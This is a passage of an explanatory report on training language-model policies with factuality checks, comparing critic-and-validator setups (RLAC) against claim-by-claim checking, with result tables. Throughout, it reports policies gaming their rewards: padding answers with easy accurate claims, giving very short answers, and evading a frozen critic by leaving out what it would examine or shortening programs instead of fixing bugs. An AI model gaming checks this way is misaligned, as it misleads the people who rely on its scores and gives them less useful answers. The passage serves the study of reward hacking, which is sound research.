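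Chen and colleagues also tried a version of VeriScore that counted the share of claims the evidence did not contradict. The policy again wrote accurate but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell, so false flags for missing evidence were not the only cause of this behavior. A policy could still raise its percentage by adding easy claims, which would not work if a single contradiction made the whole answer fail.

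Under the contradiction check, a policy trained with a weak penalty on drift learned to give very short answers, which contain little to contradict. Tripling the penalty prevented this. The researchers also stopped training whenever a score on any general test dropped by more than 10%, so evasion had not gone far in the published policies.

### A validator that rules on the objection

Another way to limit false flags is to check each one before it affects the policy. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to write short biographies while a critic had to name the claim most likely to be false. A separate validator confirmed that the claim appeared in the sentence the critic cited, to guard against invented quotations, and then checked it against Wikipedia. The critic received a reward of 1 and the policy 0 if the claim was false, and the reverse if it was true.

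For each of 120 people, the policy wrote ten biographies and the critic made four objections to each biography. Wu and colleagues then used 50 other people to compare the result with FactTune-FS, a method that checks every claim. The table covers eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct (FactScore) | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
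| Before training | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 | |
| FactTune-FS | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| Critic and validator | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

The critic's version needed 5.7 times fewer checks. Its FactScore lead of 0.022 is modest, given that repeated runs with the smaller Qwen3-4B varied by about 0.016. After training, the policy wrote more correct facts than before and three-quarters fewer incorrect ones. But its instructions required exactly eight sentences, which left it little room to avoid objections by writing less.

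By the sixteenth round of training, the validator rejected about 60% of the critic's objections. Without this check, most objections would have penalized the policy for true statements. Because of the validator, a false objection does not directly reduce the policy's reward, although it wastes a chance to find a real error. Early in training, when the critic often flagged minor or imaginary mistakes, the policy's FactScore fell from 0.653 to 0.641 before it began to rise.

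Two further runs with Qwen3-4B show how much depends on the other parts of the design.

| Training setup | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| Validator replaced with random verdicts | 19.84 | 12.83 | 0.607 |
| Critic frozen, validator working | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| Critic trained, validator working | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |

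Random verdicts made the policy slightly less accurate but did not make it write less. This fits the earlier finding that a policy can't escape random errors by changing its style. In this design, the critic also raises the same number of objections however many claims a biography contains, so the policy can't reduce the number of objections by being brief.

With a frozen critic, the policy became evasive, even though the validator still dismissed false objections. It wrote fewer correct facts than before training, yet earned the highest FactScore of the four. The validator's dismissal rate rose to about 81% as the policy learned what the critic usually looked for. Wu and colleagues saw the same evasion in programming, where a policy facing a frozen critic simplified or shortened its programs instead of fixing bugs. Checking objections keeps false ones from lowering the reward, but a policy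 can still learn to avoid true objections by leaving out whatever the critic would examine.

In the programming version, the critic proposes a test input, and the validator runs both the policy's program and a reference program on it. This check would reject the invented IndexError in the `last_n` example, because the program would return the right list. But another model wrote the reference program. If the critic picks an input for which the task doesn't define the correct behavior, two reasonable programs may behave differently, and the policy's program would be marked wrong. The hidden tests in SWE-Gym wrongly rejected patches for the same reason. The Wikipedia check could similarly count a true fact as an error if Wikipedia omits it. The validator's error rate therefore needs to be measured on objections to answers that specialists have confirmed to be correct.
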